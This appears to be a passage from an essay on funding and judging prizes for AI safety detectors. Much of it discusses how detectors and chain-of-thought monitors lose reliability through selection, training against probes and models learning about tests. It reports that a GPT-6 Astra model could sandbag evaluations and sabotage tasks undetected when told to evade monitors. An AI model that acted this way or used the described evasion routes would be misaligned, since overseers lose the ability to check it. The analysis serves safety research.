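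A strict rule could also reject defences that are useful for a while. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) observes that keeping a design secret makes attacks harder, although an attacker who adapts can get round it. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence would last twelve months if kept secret but only two if published, and that developers need nine months to build something better. The secret defence would last until the replacement was ready, but the published one would fail seven months before then. That gap would be smaller if publication let more people work on the replacement.

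A sponsor that required complete security would have almost nothing to pay for. The adversarially trained image classifier of 2017 was an advance, yet it mislabelled more than half of the images under a strong attack. The sponsor could instead pay according to how much time and money skilled testers need to break a defence once they know its full design. A defence they broke in an afternoon would earn little, even if it had held up for a year while its design was secret.

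## What happens to a detection method once it is famous and rewarded?

A detection method usually becomes less reliable once developers know about it and have something to gain by passing it. They can select models that already pass or train models to pass, and a model can learn about the method from published text. A large prize would encourage this, because it would make the winning detector famous and might turn it into a standard that companies have to meet.

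In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Economists call this Goodhart's law. The same could happen to Messenger's scanner for tampered models, which looks for a wide gap between a model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests. A wide gap is currently some evidence of intact safety training, since hardly anyone builds models with the scanner in mind. If hosting sites refused models with a narrow gap, people would look for ways to widen it, and a wide gap would become weaker evidence that the safety training was intact.

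### Choosing a model that passes

A developer can defeat a detector by selection without understanding it or meaning to cheat. Suppose a detector misses 5% of bad models, and a developer makes 20 bad variants by changing the training data or the random starting point. If the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

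1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The developer can then release that variant and truthfully report that it passed.

Real variants are rarely independent. Twenty models from one company share most of their training data and may have the same fault in the same form. If the detector always gave them the same pass-or-fail result, the chance of at least one passing would stay at 5% however many the company tried. But a developer who also sees scores can keep adjusting whichever variant came closest to passing, which could push the chance above 64%.

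A contest can have the same result even if each team gets only one attempt. If 20 teams each enter one bad model, the chance that at least one passes is again 64%, and the sponsor may well pay that team. To avoid this, the sponsor would have to give the winner a new test.

Selection of this kind seems to have affected Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few companies test private variants before a release and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Even if 27 variants were equally good, random error would give one of them the highest score. If that error had a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would on average be about 20 points too high. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended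 testing before release as useful to developers. Because the Arena measures what people like, the case is evidence about selection in general, but not about how often detectors miss unsafe models.

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during a test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Volkswagen's engineers could write it because the laboratory procedure was public and hardly varied. The discrepancy came to light after researchers at West Virginia University drove cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

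Volkswagen knew its cars were cheating on emissions tests, and the law could punish it. But a company that tries 20 models and picks the only one that passes a detection test may honestly believe it has found a good one.

### Training against a detector

Training can teach a model to evade a monitor. Training is a more powerful search than trying variants, because each result determines the next change to the model. The model might lose the fault, or it might keep the fault and lose the sign that the detector measures. The outcome probably depends on which is easier to learn.

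Goodfire has tested using probes, which are simple classifiers, to train models away from unwanted behaviour. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* accepts that the obvious method, adjusting the model directly to lower the probe's reading, fails because the model learns to fool the probe. But the company thinks more careful methods can avoid this.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) describe one such method. They wanted to reduce hallucinations (false claims presented as fact) in Gemma 3 12B, Google's open-weight model. Checking claims is slow and expensive, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check a sample of Gemma's answers. They then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal state.

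Two of the probes find factual claims and estimate whether each is false. If Gemma gives the wrong year for a treaty and the probes flag it, Gemma can keep the claim, withdraw it or correct it. Two other probes grade the withdrawal or correction, and their grades supply most of the information in the reward. The untrained Gemma also checks that the new text is readable and on topic.

The main precaution is to run the grading probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new model's text, rather than on the model in training. Changing its internal state therefore earns the new model no reward unless its text also changes. It could still find wording that misleads a probe, but that seems to have been harder than learning to make good corrections.

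Hallucinations fell by 58% overall, although the trained model alone accounted for only a small part of this:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unprompted | 10 |
| Corrections inserted in an answer make the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
| The corrections fix individual errors | 13 |

These figures come from a system that generated 32 candidate corrections each time and used the probes to help choose one. The untrained Gemma, using the same detection probes and inserting its own corrections, achieved roughly half the total reduction. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6), so the reduction didn't come simply from making fewer claims. It did about as well as the original on most standard benchmarks but lost two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

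Other developers might want to copy the method because it saves money. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 calculating rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimated that using Gemini as the judge would have cost about $344,000.

### Did Goodfire's probes still work?

The grading probes seem to have kept working after training. When the researchers ran them on the trained model's internal state instead of the frozen copy's, the corrections the probes picked succeeded about as often. The test used a single training run of 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues accept that more training might change the result. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's summary for a wider audience, calls it "only a first data point".

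The detecting probes also worked on the trained model, though not very well. They caught 56% of its hallucinations, and 85% of the claims they flagged were indeed false. Goodfire's essay says that the probe can still detect hallucinations after training, but this is less surprising than the essay suggests because these probes never supplied the reward. The dispute depends instead on the result for the grading probes, which judge corrections.

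The choice of fault also made the experiment easier. A model gains nothing in particular from a wrong date, and it can easily learn to say "I'm not sure of the year." A model that deceives users to complete a task might lose much more reward by becoming honest, so concealment could be easier to learn than honesty. Gemini both supplied the training labels and graded the final answers. If it consistently mistook a certain kind of false claim for a true one, neither the reward nor the evaluation would reveal the error, although the researchers did check samples by hand.

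*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026), from another research group, also rewards models according to an internal signal. It freezes the component that calculates the reward throughout training, and leaves to future work whether that component could safely change along with the models. The two papers therefore support only the version of the method in which that component stays frozen.

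### The dispute over training on internals

Critics have called training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". They want developers to keep at least one test that training has never touched. If a developer trains only on behaviour, it can still look for hidden intentions in the model's written reasoning. If it trains on that reasoning too, it can still examine the model's internal state. Once it has also trained on the internal state, a clean result could mean either that the fault is gone or that the model now represents it in a form the tools can't read, and the developer would have no untouched test left to tell which.

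The critics also suspect that Goodfire will end up selling such methods to frontier developers. They expect developers to adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides faults, and they think someone should have to show that it doesn't before developers adopt it.

Defenders of training on a model's internals reply that interpretability covers many tools, and that training which breaks a simple probe may leave a more complicated one intact. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and they see no reason in principle to allow training on behaviour but not on internals. The reward models in RLHF already work much like a probe on a model's last layer, and developers have used them for years without obviously ruining interpretability. The critics may also be protecting a test that doesn't exist, since nobody has yet built a lie detector for AI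 that the defenders would trust.

Defenders disagree with critics, and with one another, about which versions are dangerous. One defender worried most about retraining the probe about every hundred steps, because a model trained against a series of new probes is under pressure to become unreadable to all of them, while one trained against a fixed probe may remain readable to a new one. He was less worried about methods like Goodfire's, in which the probe only supplies a reward. A critic guessed the opposite, that learning from rewards might teach a model to think in ways that avoid many probes at once, whereas direct adjustment might break only the probe being used. Participants also disagreed about how soon this would matter. The defender thought frontier developers would find the technique too awkward to add to their training systems, but another participant thought he could add it in a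 few days.

Experiments can answer these questions, which is a good reason to run them on small models. A sponsor considering a prize for a detector would want to know how much training the detector can withstand before it stops working. The critics' argument is stronger against a company that uses its only good detectors to train its most capable model than against these experiments.

Goodfire has since moved closer to frontier training. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, on 16 November 2026. Goodfire's task is to monitor and debug training runs. Monitoring a run is different from using a probe as a reward, but it can have the same effect. If engineers respond to an alarm by changing the training data until the alarm stops, they are selecting models that pass the detector.

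### What happened to chain-of-thought monitoring

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers use other models to search this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called this monitoring a valuable but possibly fragile opportunity and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

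OpenAI tries to keep the graders that calculate rewards from reading chains of thought. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model might otherwise learn to write misleading reasoning. Graders still read chains of thought by accident during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research examined the evidence that this had not damaged monitoring in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. The accident shows how a developer could make a detector unreliable without deciding to. OpenAI kept the policy and said it was improving its internal processes.

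Monitoring a model's chain of thought has become harder anyway. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When told to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. OpenAI had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the company concluded that developers need ways to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

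Training against monitors is not the only possible cause of this. Astra is generally more capable than earlier models, and that could include more control over what it writes. Fortune (2026) also describes experts' alarm at its use of looped transformers, an architecture that runs text through the same layers repeatedly. They mainly feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor.

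The change was still quick. Earlier OpenAI research had found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make models meaningfully harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had treated the models' lack of control as reassuring. A prize panel that judged chain-of-thought monitoring on that evidence would probably have overestimated how long it would keep working. Judges should therefore specify which models a detector worked on, and when.

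### Learning about a detector from published text

News articles, tutorials and forum posts about a detector that earned a billion-dollar reward would soon become training data for new models. Whether that matters depends on what a model can do with the information.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a related effect in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. For 2,671 of the scenarios, the researchers generated thousands of documents about AI systems in similar situations, including news stories, research papers and fiction. They generated none for the other 1,503. The table gives the proportion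 of misaligned choices before any safety training.

| Training data | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The effect of the positive documents lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. The negative documents had a less consistent effect. After the same later training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

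*Alignment Pretraining* shows a change in behaviour but not evasion. No scenario included a detector that the model could evade, and the models were too weak for realistic tests of deception. The researchers suggest that detailed discussion of chain-of-thought monitoring could help a model work out when someone is reading its reasoning, but they didn't test this.

The amount of added text was also unusually large, at five billion tokens, or about 1% of the training data. By comparison, a hypothetical 10,000 articles about a prize-winning detector, at 2,000 tokens each, would total 20 million tokens, which is 250 times less. But this isn't very reassuring, because a model may need less text to learn a fact than to acquire a tendency.

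A model that has read about a detector can evade it only if it remembers the description, recognises the test, has some reason to behave differently and can change what the detector measures. The last condition is easy to meet if the detector checks only answers, because the model can give a different one. It is harder to meet with a probe, which measures the model's internal state. Knowing how a lie detector works doesn't necessarily let someone control their pulse, and reading about a probe may not help a model control its internal state. Publication alone therefore probably threatens behavioural tests more than probes. Chain-of-thought monitors are somewhere in between, and Astra's greater control over its reasoning makes them more vulnerable.

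### How to keep a detector useful

A sponsor could publish how a detector works but keep the test cases secret, which is the usual protection against a model that has learnt the answers. Tice and colleagues used their 1,503 unmatched scenarios similarly, to check that the models had learnt more than how to handle situations they had read about. OpenAI has released some of its monitorability tests, while others rely on private or restricted data.

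Every result from a hidden test reveals something about the test, so its owner has to limit the number of attempts. If a developer may try 20 independent variants and the owner wants no more than a 5% chance that a bad one passes, the detector can miss only about 0.26% of bad models, or one in 390. Hiding the questions also doesn't help if the model recognises the kind of test. Regulators could have kept the speeds in their emissions test secret, but Volkswagen's software would still have detected the laboratory because the steering wheel didn't move.

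The owner of a detector could also vary the detector itself. With a probe, the owner could publish the method but keep secret which layer it reads and which examples it is trained on, and change both after each round of tests. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, because the secret part is small and easy to replace. It makes it harder to select for models that evade detection, since a model that evades the public version may not evade the secret one. It would do little about a model that has become unreadable to simple probes in general.

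Using several detectors helps a great deal if their errors are independent. The table below gives the chance that at least one bad variant passes every detector when each detector alone misses 5% of them.

| Bad variants tried | One detector | Two independent detectors | Two detectors that both miss the same 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 2% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 22% | 87% |

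The last column is probably more realistic than the one before it. Goodfire responds to its critics by proposing interpretability tools that need few resources for training, and different, more resource-intensive ones for testing. But it concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent they can be. Combining a probe with a behavioural test and a chain-of-thought monitor should give more independence than combining three probes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar policy of using several layers of protection, so that one can fail without disaster.

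Adding detectors also means rejecting more good models. If each detector wrongly flags 5% of good models and their errors are independent, requiring a model to pass two detectors rejects almost 10% of good models, and requiring three rejects about 14%. Developers who know this will be tempted to dismiss a single failure as a false alarm.

A sponsor could also rotate detectors, using one for testing this year and letting developers train against it next year, when a new one replaces it. Developers would then get some benefit from the old detector without spoiling the current one. Testers would need to run the old and new detectors on the same models for a while to tell whether a change in results came from the models or the test. They would also need new detectors as fast as the old ones become unreliable, which a series of smaller prizes might encourage better than one large award. Rotation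 differs from the repeated retraining that worries some of Goodfire's defenders, as long as developers don't train against the new detector while it is in use.

Testers can only keep a detector in reserve if they know which detectors developers have already used. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such a document could list every detector that influenced training or the choice of model. Without that list, an outside tester might treat a passing result as independent evidence when the developer had been using the same detector for months.

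Filtering the training data limits only what models learn by reading, and doesn't stop a developer from selecting models or training them against the detector. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the filter removed about 9% of the original text and barely changed average performance on general benchmarks (0.48, compared with 0.49). A filter aimed only at technical descriptions of particular detectors would remove far less, and would keep examples of good AI behaviour, which seem to be useful. But every developer would have to apply it, and a model that knows nothing about monitoring would be less help to safety researchers. A model with web access could also look up the detector during the test. Testers could turn off web access, but a model that usually has it might take its absence as a sign of a test.

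## Why do prizes demand disclosure, and what is lost without it?

Most prizes pay only winners who reveal their methods, even though keeping part of a detector secret can help it stay effective longer. Disclosure lets other people check the claim, spreads the method, makes the award look fair, and stops the winner from taking the prize and then selling the secret. A sponsor that wants to keep an alignment result confidential has to achieve these four things some other way.

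The rules of four prizes show how much disclosure requirements can vary. Britain offered the longitude reward in 1714 for a way to find how far east or west a ship was. The Millennium Prizes reward mathematical proofs, the Netflix Prize rewarded predictions of how customers would rate films, and the ARC Prize rewards AI systems that solve unfamiliar puzzles.

| Prize | What the winner hands over | Who sees it | When |
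|---|---|---|---|
| Longitude reward, under a 1765 Act | Explanation, drawings, timekeepers | A panel of experts, and soon the public | Before half the money |
| Millennium Prizes | Complete proof | Everyone | At least two years before payment |
| Netflix Prize | Code and description | Judges see both, the public only the description | Before payment |
| ARC Prize 2026 | Code and methods | Everyone | Before the official score |

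### Checking the claim

The Millennium Prizes rely most on public checking. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires a solver to publish the proof in a refereed outlet of worldwide repute rather than send it to the institute, wait at least two years, and win general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute will consider appointing a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field, only after the solver has met these conditions. By then, other mathematicians have done most of the checking without pay.

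The institute keeps its own deliberations confidential for 50 years unless its boards agree to release them, and it does not have to explain its decisions to authors. This is tolerable because anyone who doubts a decision can read the proof. A sponsor that also kept the entry secret would be asking for far more trust.

A two-year wait between publication and award would have some value for alignment prizes. Chain-of-thought monitoring looked more dependable in 2025 than it did a year later, and a sponsor that waited would have noticed the change. But attackers would also have access to the method during those two years, which is rarely a concern with a mathematical proof.

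Judges can check some claims without learning the method. Delaney mentions a $50,000 contest, run by Jane Street and Dwarkesh, to find the hidden trigger in a backdoored model. Judges can test a proposed trigger by giving it to the model. But success on one model doesn't show that the method would work on others, and a large safety prize would mostly be paying for a method that does.

### Spreading the method

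A navigator can work out local time from the sun. If a clock on board still shows the time at the port of departure, every four minutes of difference means one degree of longitude. John Harrison, a carpenter and self-taught clockmaker, built a watch accurate enough for this, now called H4. In February 1765 the Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, confirmed that H4 had met the strictest limits of the 1714 Act on a voyage to Barbados.

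Harrison thought he had earned the full £20,000, but the Board of Longitude wanted to be sure that other people could make watches like his H4. Under the terms that became law on 10 May 1765, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, he would receive £10,000 when he demonstrated how H4 worked and the other £10,000, less earlier payments, when other makers could produce similar timekeepers. A Board proposal from the same year put the next payment at £7,500, presumably after deducting advances, and required him to hand over his timekeepers for public use.

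Harrison explained the watch under oath to six experts and Nevil Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, who certified on 22 August that he had answered every question. He handed over the watch, H4, in late October, when he received the certificate for the rest of the first £10,000. An Act of 1763 had offered him £5,000 for a full account of the watch, according to Book Addiction, a bookseller's site, but that earlier attempt to buy the explanation failed.

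The disclosure worked, though slowly. Thomas Mudge, a watchmaker on the panel, told the House of Commons that he could make these watches as well as Harrison could. But marine timekeepers stayed expensive until later makers simplified the design, and they became common only in the early 1800s. Harrison complained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne*, his 1767 attack on the Board, that he had asked to borrow H4 so that workmen could copy its parts and he could find out which expensive ones were unnecessary. The Board refused. It may have delayed the cheaper version it wanted by taking the only good example away from the person who understood it best.

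### Paying the winner only once

Harrison also hoped for rewards from foreign governments. By his account, the Board and its panel promised on their honour to keep his explanation secret so that he could seek those rewards. Less than a month later, a newspaper printed a description signed by William Ludlam, one of the panel, and the Board then published the drawings. Harrison was not a neutral witness, but Royal Museums Greenwich agrees that the commissioners wanted to publish and he wanted to protect his methods.

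Publication benefited the public, since Britain had paid for the idea and its sailors needed it. But Harrison lost his chance of foreign rewards while half of his British reward was still unpaid. He got more money only in 1773, after appealing to George III. According to the Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, the criteria for winning were then rewritten. A sponsor that promises secrecy and later decides to publish should expect a similar quarrel, so it needs to settle whether it will publish before anyone reveals a method.

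Netflix used a licence instead. Its 2006 to 2009 contest offered $1 million for predictions 10% more accurate than the company's own. Knowledge Ecology International's *The Netflix prize, about to be won* quotes the clause under which winners gave Netflix an irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive licence. The winners couldn't charge Netflix again but could license the work to other companies. The ARC Prize goes further by requiring entrants to release their own code on terms close to giving up copyright, so anyone can use it for free.

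No rule can make a team claim a prize. If *P* is the prize, and *V* is how much more the team would earn from its method by keeping it secret than by publishing it, a team that cares only about money will disclose when *P* is greater than *V*. Suppose one frontier developer would pay $3 billion for exclusive use of a training method, and publishing it would bring the team $500 million in income other than the prize. Then *V* is $2.5 billion, and the team won't disclose the method for a $1 billion prize.

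The results with the largest capability spillover are likely to have the highest *V*, so a strict disclosure requirement would tend to attract the safer results and leave some of the riskiest in private hands. This would limit the harm the sponsor causes by publishing, but a developer that bought a risky method would still have it, and nobody outside the company could check it.

### Making the award look fair

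Netflix (2006) told entrants that the winner must "describe to the world how you did it and why it works". When the contest ended in July 2009, two university professors and two Netflix engineers spent several weeks validating the winner. Netflix announced that it would publish the winning submission and the hidden ratings used to score the contest, which would let losing teams recalculate the scores.

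Harrison had no such opportunity. The Board ruled that H4 had missed the required accuracy on its first trial, a voyage to Jamaica, and refused to show him the calculations. He saw them only three years later, when they went before the House of Commons. He said that two of the three calculations proved nothing and that the third was in his favour. When H4 later did badly in ten months of tests at Greenwich, he accused Maskelyne, who ran them, of having a financial interest in a rival method based on the moon. The public already had a full account of the watch, but this did not settle a dispute about the judges. A fair award may require the sponsor to disclose more than the winner does.

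Disclosure by the sponsor can also do harm. Netflix gave entrants about 100 million customer ratings, with the names removed, so that they could build and test their methods. Two computer scientists then showed they could identify some customers by comparing those ratings with film reviews posted elsewhere. Netflix planned a second contest in 2010 but cancelled it because of the Federal Trade Commission's privacy concerns, according to HeroX, a company that runs prize competitions.

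The hazard came from the data every entrant received at the start, not from the winning method, so a rule about the winner's paper could not have removed it. The equivalents in an alignment contest would be collections of working jailbreaks, examples of dangerous requests, or models trained to deceive. A sponsor could keep these on its own computers and let entrants run their methods there, though this would make it harder for outsiders to take part.

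### When should entrants have to share?

The organisers of the ARC Prize (unrelated to the Alignment Research Center) have changed their answer to this question. In their contest, AI systems solve puzzles by working out the rule that links a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. The organisers want to speed up progress towards AGI, the opposite of what most alignment sponsors want, so their contest shows how well a disclosure requirement works when the sponsor does not want to withhold anything.

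In the 2024 contest, entrants could see their scores before deciding whether to publish. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team called MindsAI scored highest, with 55.5%, but was ineligible for a prize because it kept its code secret. First place went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. MindsAI had pioneered test-time training for these puzzles, which means adjusting a model on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Other teams knew that the technique worked and invented their own versions, so MindsAI finished only two percentage points ahead despite its secrecy.

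The next year, the organisers required entrants to share their solutions before seeing their final scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on a harder set of puzzles. A team called NVARC won with 24.0% by building on the ARChitects' published 2024 entry. The ARChitects came second with 16.5%, using a new approach. MindsAI came third and published its solution.

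The ARChitects' published entry helped the field, but it also helped a rival team, NVARC, beat them and win $25,000 to their $10,000. If a billion dollars were at stake, few teams would publish a promising method while the contest was still open.

In 2026, ARC Prize still requires entrants in all three of its contests to release all their own code and methods before they receive official private scores. For the contest that continues the 2025 puzzles, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* states that prize-eligible entrants will be removed if they don't publish.

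Requiring teams to commit to publishing before the scores are known prevents a team from learning that it has the best method and then withdrawing to avoid disclosing it. However, the losers have to publish too. An alignment sponsor could instead have every entrant agree to confidentiality before learning the result. It would need to pay the losers something, since they would be giving up the right to publish or sell their work.

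Netflix's rules were a compromise. Wikipedia's *Netflix Prize* (2010) records that winners gave the judges their source code, but Netflix published only a description of their method. A description is less useful than code to unskilled attackers, but the method is harder to check without the code. Like MindsAI, Netflix teams could keep everything secret by not claiming the prize.

### What nineteenth-century inventions show

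Economic historians have studied disclosure mostly by comparing prizes with patents, which require an inventor to describe the invention in return for a temporary monopoly. Zorina Khan compared patented inventions with unpatented ones shown for prizes at industrial fairs in New York. Patented inventions clustered in neighbouring counties in a way that suggested inventors were learning from one another. The prize exhibits showed this pattern much less. Khan thinks disclosure may be part of the reason, since an exhibitor could win a medal without explaining how the invention worked.

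Petra Moser used the catalogues of the world's fairs of 1851 and 1876 to study what people invented. Inventors from countries without patent laws concentrated on industries in which they could keep their methods secret, such as scientific instruments. She later found that chemists patented more once advances in chemistry made their products easier for rivals to analyse, and that invention in the industry then became less concentrated in a few places.

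Both historians' findings suggest that ideas spread further when inventors have to describe them, but neither isolates the effect of disclosure, because a patent also gives its owner a monopoly and the fairs had no rules like the ARC Prize's. Moser's work also raises a concern for an alignment prize. If researchers prefer inventions they can hide, a contest that lets winners keep their methods secret could draw them towards training recipes, which are hard to infer from a finished model, and away from ideas that others would quickly copy.

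### Do prizes discourage sharing?

Delaney argues that public prizes are poorly suited to sensitive fields like alignment, because much of their power comes from publicity. He adds that prizes discourage collaboration and open science, so teams repeat one another's intermediate work. To address this second problem, he proposes paying for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the teams share them.

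The first public contest on ARC-AGI, the puzzle set behind the ARC Prize, supports his diagnosis. In that 2020 contest, the best entry solved 20% of the private test, but all the entries combined could have solved 49%, according to Chollet and colleagues. The teams had solved different puzzles, and the contest gave them little reason to combine their methods.

Rivals sometimes cooperate, however. Three teams merged to form the one that won the Netflix Prize, because blending several sets of predictions usually improved accuracy. Netflix also paid $50,000 each year for the best result so far, if it improved enough on the previous one, and required the winners to describe their methods publicly.

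The ARC Prize has since tried almost exactly what Delaney proposes. Its newest contest uses video-game-like environments in which an AI agent has to work out the goal for itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* sets aside $75,000 for teams that publish their solutions by two deadlines during the contest. ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first $37,500 to three entries and invited newcomers to copy them. The second- and third-placed entries both started from the organisers' template, which shows that teams readily build on shared code.

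The payments may be too small to persuade a team that is close to winning to publish its work. The grand prize, for a perfect score, is $700,000, and the first prize at each deadline is $25,000. Leaving aside the other awards, a team loses money on average by claiming the $25,000 if publishing lowers its chance of the grand prize by more than about 3.6 percentage points (25,000 ÷ 700,000). A team with little hope of a perfect score should accept, but the leading team might not. If the grand prize were $1 billion, a $10 million interim payment would be worth taking only if publishing lowered the team's chance of winning by less than one percentage point.

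Organizers can instead split a contest into stages, each with its own prizes. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* describes a contest on small neural networks that offers $50,000 in its first phase and $100,000 in its second. One of its prizes requires a written description that an independent practitioner could use to reproduce the important results. Because the first phase offers half as much money as the second, a team gives up less by sharing early than it would if nearly all the money depended on a final award.

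These contests show that sponsors can get some sharing during a competition by paying for it. But they pay people to publish, so they don't resolve Delaney's point about sensitive areas. A sponsor could make the same interim payments to teams that share with one another in confidence, but no contest here has tested that.

### What secrecy would cost alignment

Secrecy reduces the number of people who can find a mistake. Suppose each careful reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw in a winning method. The chance that at least one of *n* readers finds it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for a panel of five and more than 99% for fifty readers. Better judges can make up much of the difference. If each has a 40% chance, a panel of five will find the flaw 92% of the time. But five experts with similar training may all overlook the same flaw, even if they are paid more.

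Outsiders have already exposed weak defences against adversarial examples and against tampering with open-weight models. A confidential panel could run similar tests, but only if the sponsor paid for work that outsiders now often do without being asked.

Without disclosure, duplicated work is easier to miss because nobody sees the abandoned attempts. If 20 teams each spend three months on the same idea before finding the same fatal flaw, the last 19 waste nearly five years of work in total. The Alignment Research Center reduced this waste by publishing counterexamples while its contest was open. Organisers of a confidential contest could send entrants a list of failed ideas, as long as the teams trusted one another not to use it elsewhere. Failures are often safer to publish than successes, but explaining why a defence failed helps attackers if someone is already using that defence.

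Mistakes usually do the most harm when they are found late. If a method is published, others may find a hidden flaw within weeks, which would embarrass its inventors. If a sponsor gives the method only to a few frontier developers, they might train several models with it, and release the weights of some, before anyone notices the flaw.

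## Can a prize be judged in confidence and still be trusted?

Judges can keep a winning method secret and still give outsiders good reason to believe it passed a particular test. It is harder to convince them that the test was good, because they can't look for flaws in a method they haven't seen. Governments have been paying for secret inventions for about a century, and some of the worst disputes arose when the government that owed the money also controlled the evidence.

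### Britain's awards for radar and the jet engine

During the Second World War, the British government could take over any invention and settle with the inventor later. In May 1946 it set up a Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors to decide the harder claims. Its seven members were lawyers, scientists and businessmen, with a judge, Lord Justice Cohen, as chairman. They called witnesses and weighed evidence much as a court would, according to Time's *Radar Man*.

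Radar was a top military secret when Britain used it against German bombers. The Science Museum Group's *Transcripts of hearings relating to radar claims* records that the commission heard the claims over 44 days in 1951 and made 20 awards totalling £93,100. Robert Watson-Watt received £50,000, and E. G. Bowen and A. F. Wilkins received £12,000 each. Frank Whittle received £100,000 for his work on the jet engine. Time reported that a ministry paid him without his applying, but Kings Norton's *A Wrack Behind* mentions a recommendation from the commission.

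The commission judged most of the once-secret work in the open. It sat in public for 397 days, heard 440 claims and published four reports, according to The National Archives' *Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors (Cohen Commission)*. The title of one file, *Transcripts of proceedings and confidential reports*, suggests that it kept some material private. An alignment sponsor could likewise wait to judge a result until it was safe to publish. But Watson-Watt waited more than ten years after the Battle of Britain for his money, and few research teams could wait that long.

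An earlier commission on First World War inventions left a gap in the public record. In Hansard's *War Inventions Awards*, a member of parliament asked how much the government had paid inventors in royalties, payments or "secret awards" that the commission's reports did not mention. A minister replied that finding out would take a great deal of time and labour. A sponsor that hides the winners' names can still publish how many awards it made and what they cost.

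### When the payer controls the evidence

In the early twentieth century, Arthur Pollen and Harold Isherwood invented a mechanical computer that predicted the positions of distant targets to help warships hit them. The Royal Navy and then the US Navy copied it. Both governments invoked secrecy when the inventors sued, according to the Hoover Institution's *Analog Superpowers*, a summary of work by the historian Kate Epstein. In Britain the inventors eventually won compensation. The Churchill Archives Centre's *Papers relating to the recommendation of the Royal Commission* (2005) describes a 1925 order to pay Pollen £30,000.

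The inventors did worse in the United States. *Analog Superpowers* (Epstein, 2025) quotes the presumption in their 1937 case that government officials would act in good faith. It also quotes the diary of Henry Tizard, a British scientist who visited in 1940 and wrote that the inventors had failed to prove their case because the government refused to show them its latest equipment. An American admiral was reluctant to give Britain the details, in case people later said that Britain had passed them to the inventors. The US Navy had real secrets to protect, but its secrecy also kept the inventors from showing that it owed them money.

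The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Patent Compensation Board for such claims. The Act cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making atomic weapons or the material in them, and promised the owners compensation. Inventors without a patent could ask for an award, but only after disclosing the whole invention to the government. The board sat within the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency whose use of the inventions was in question (*Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, D.C. Circuit, 1952).

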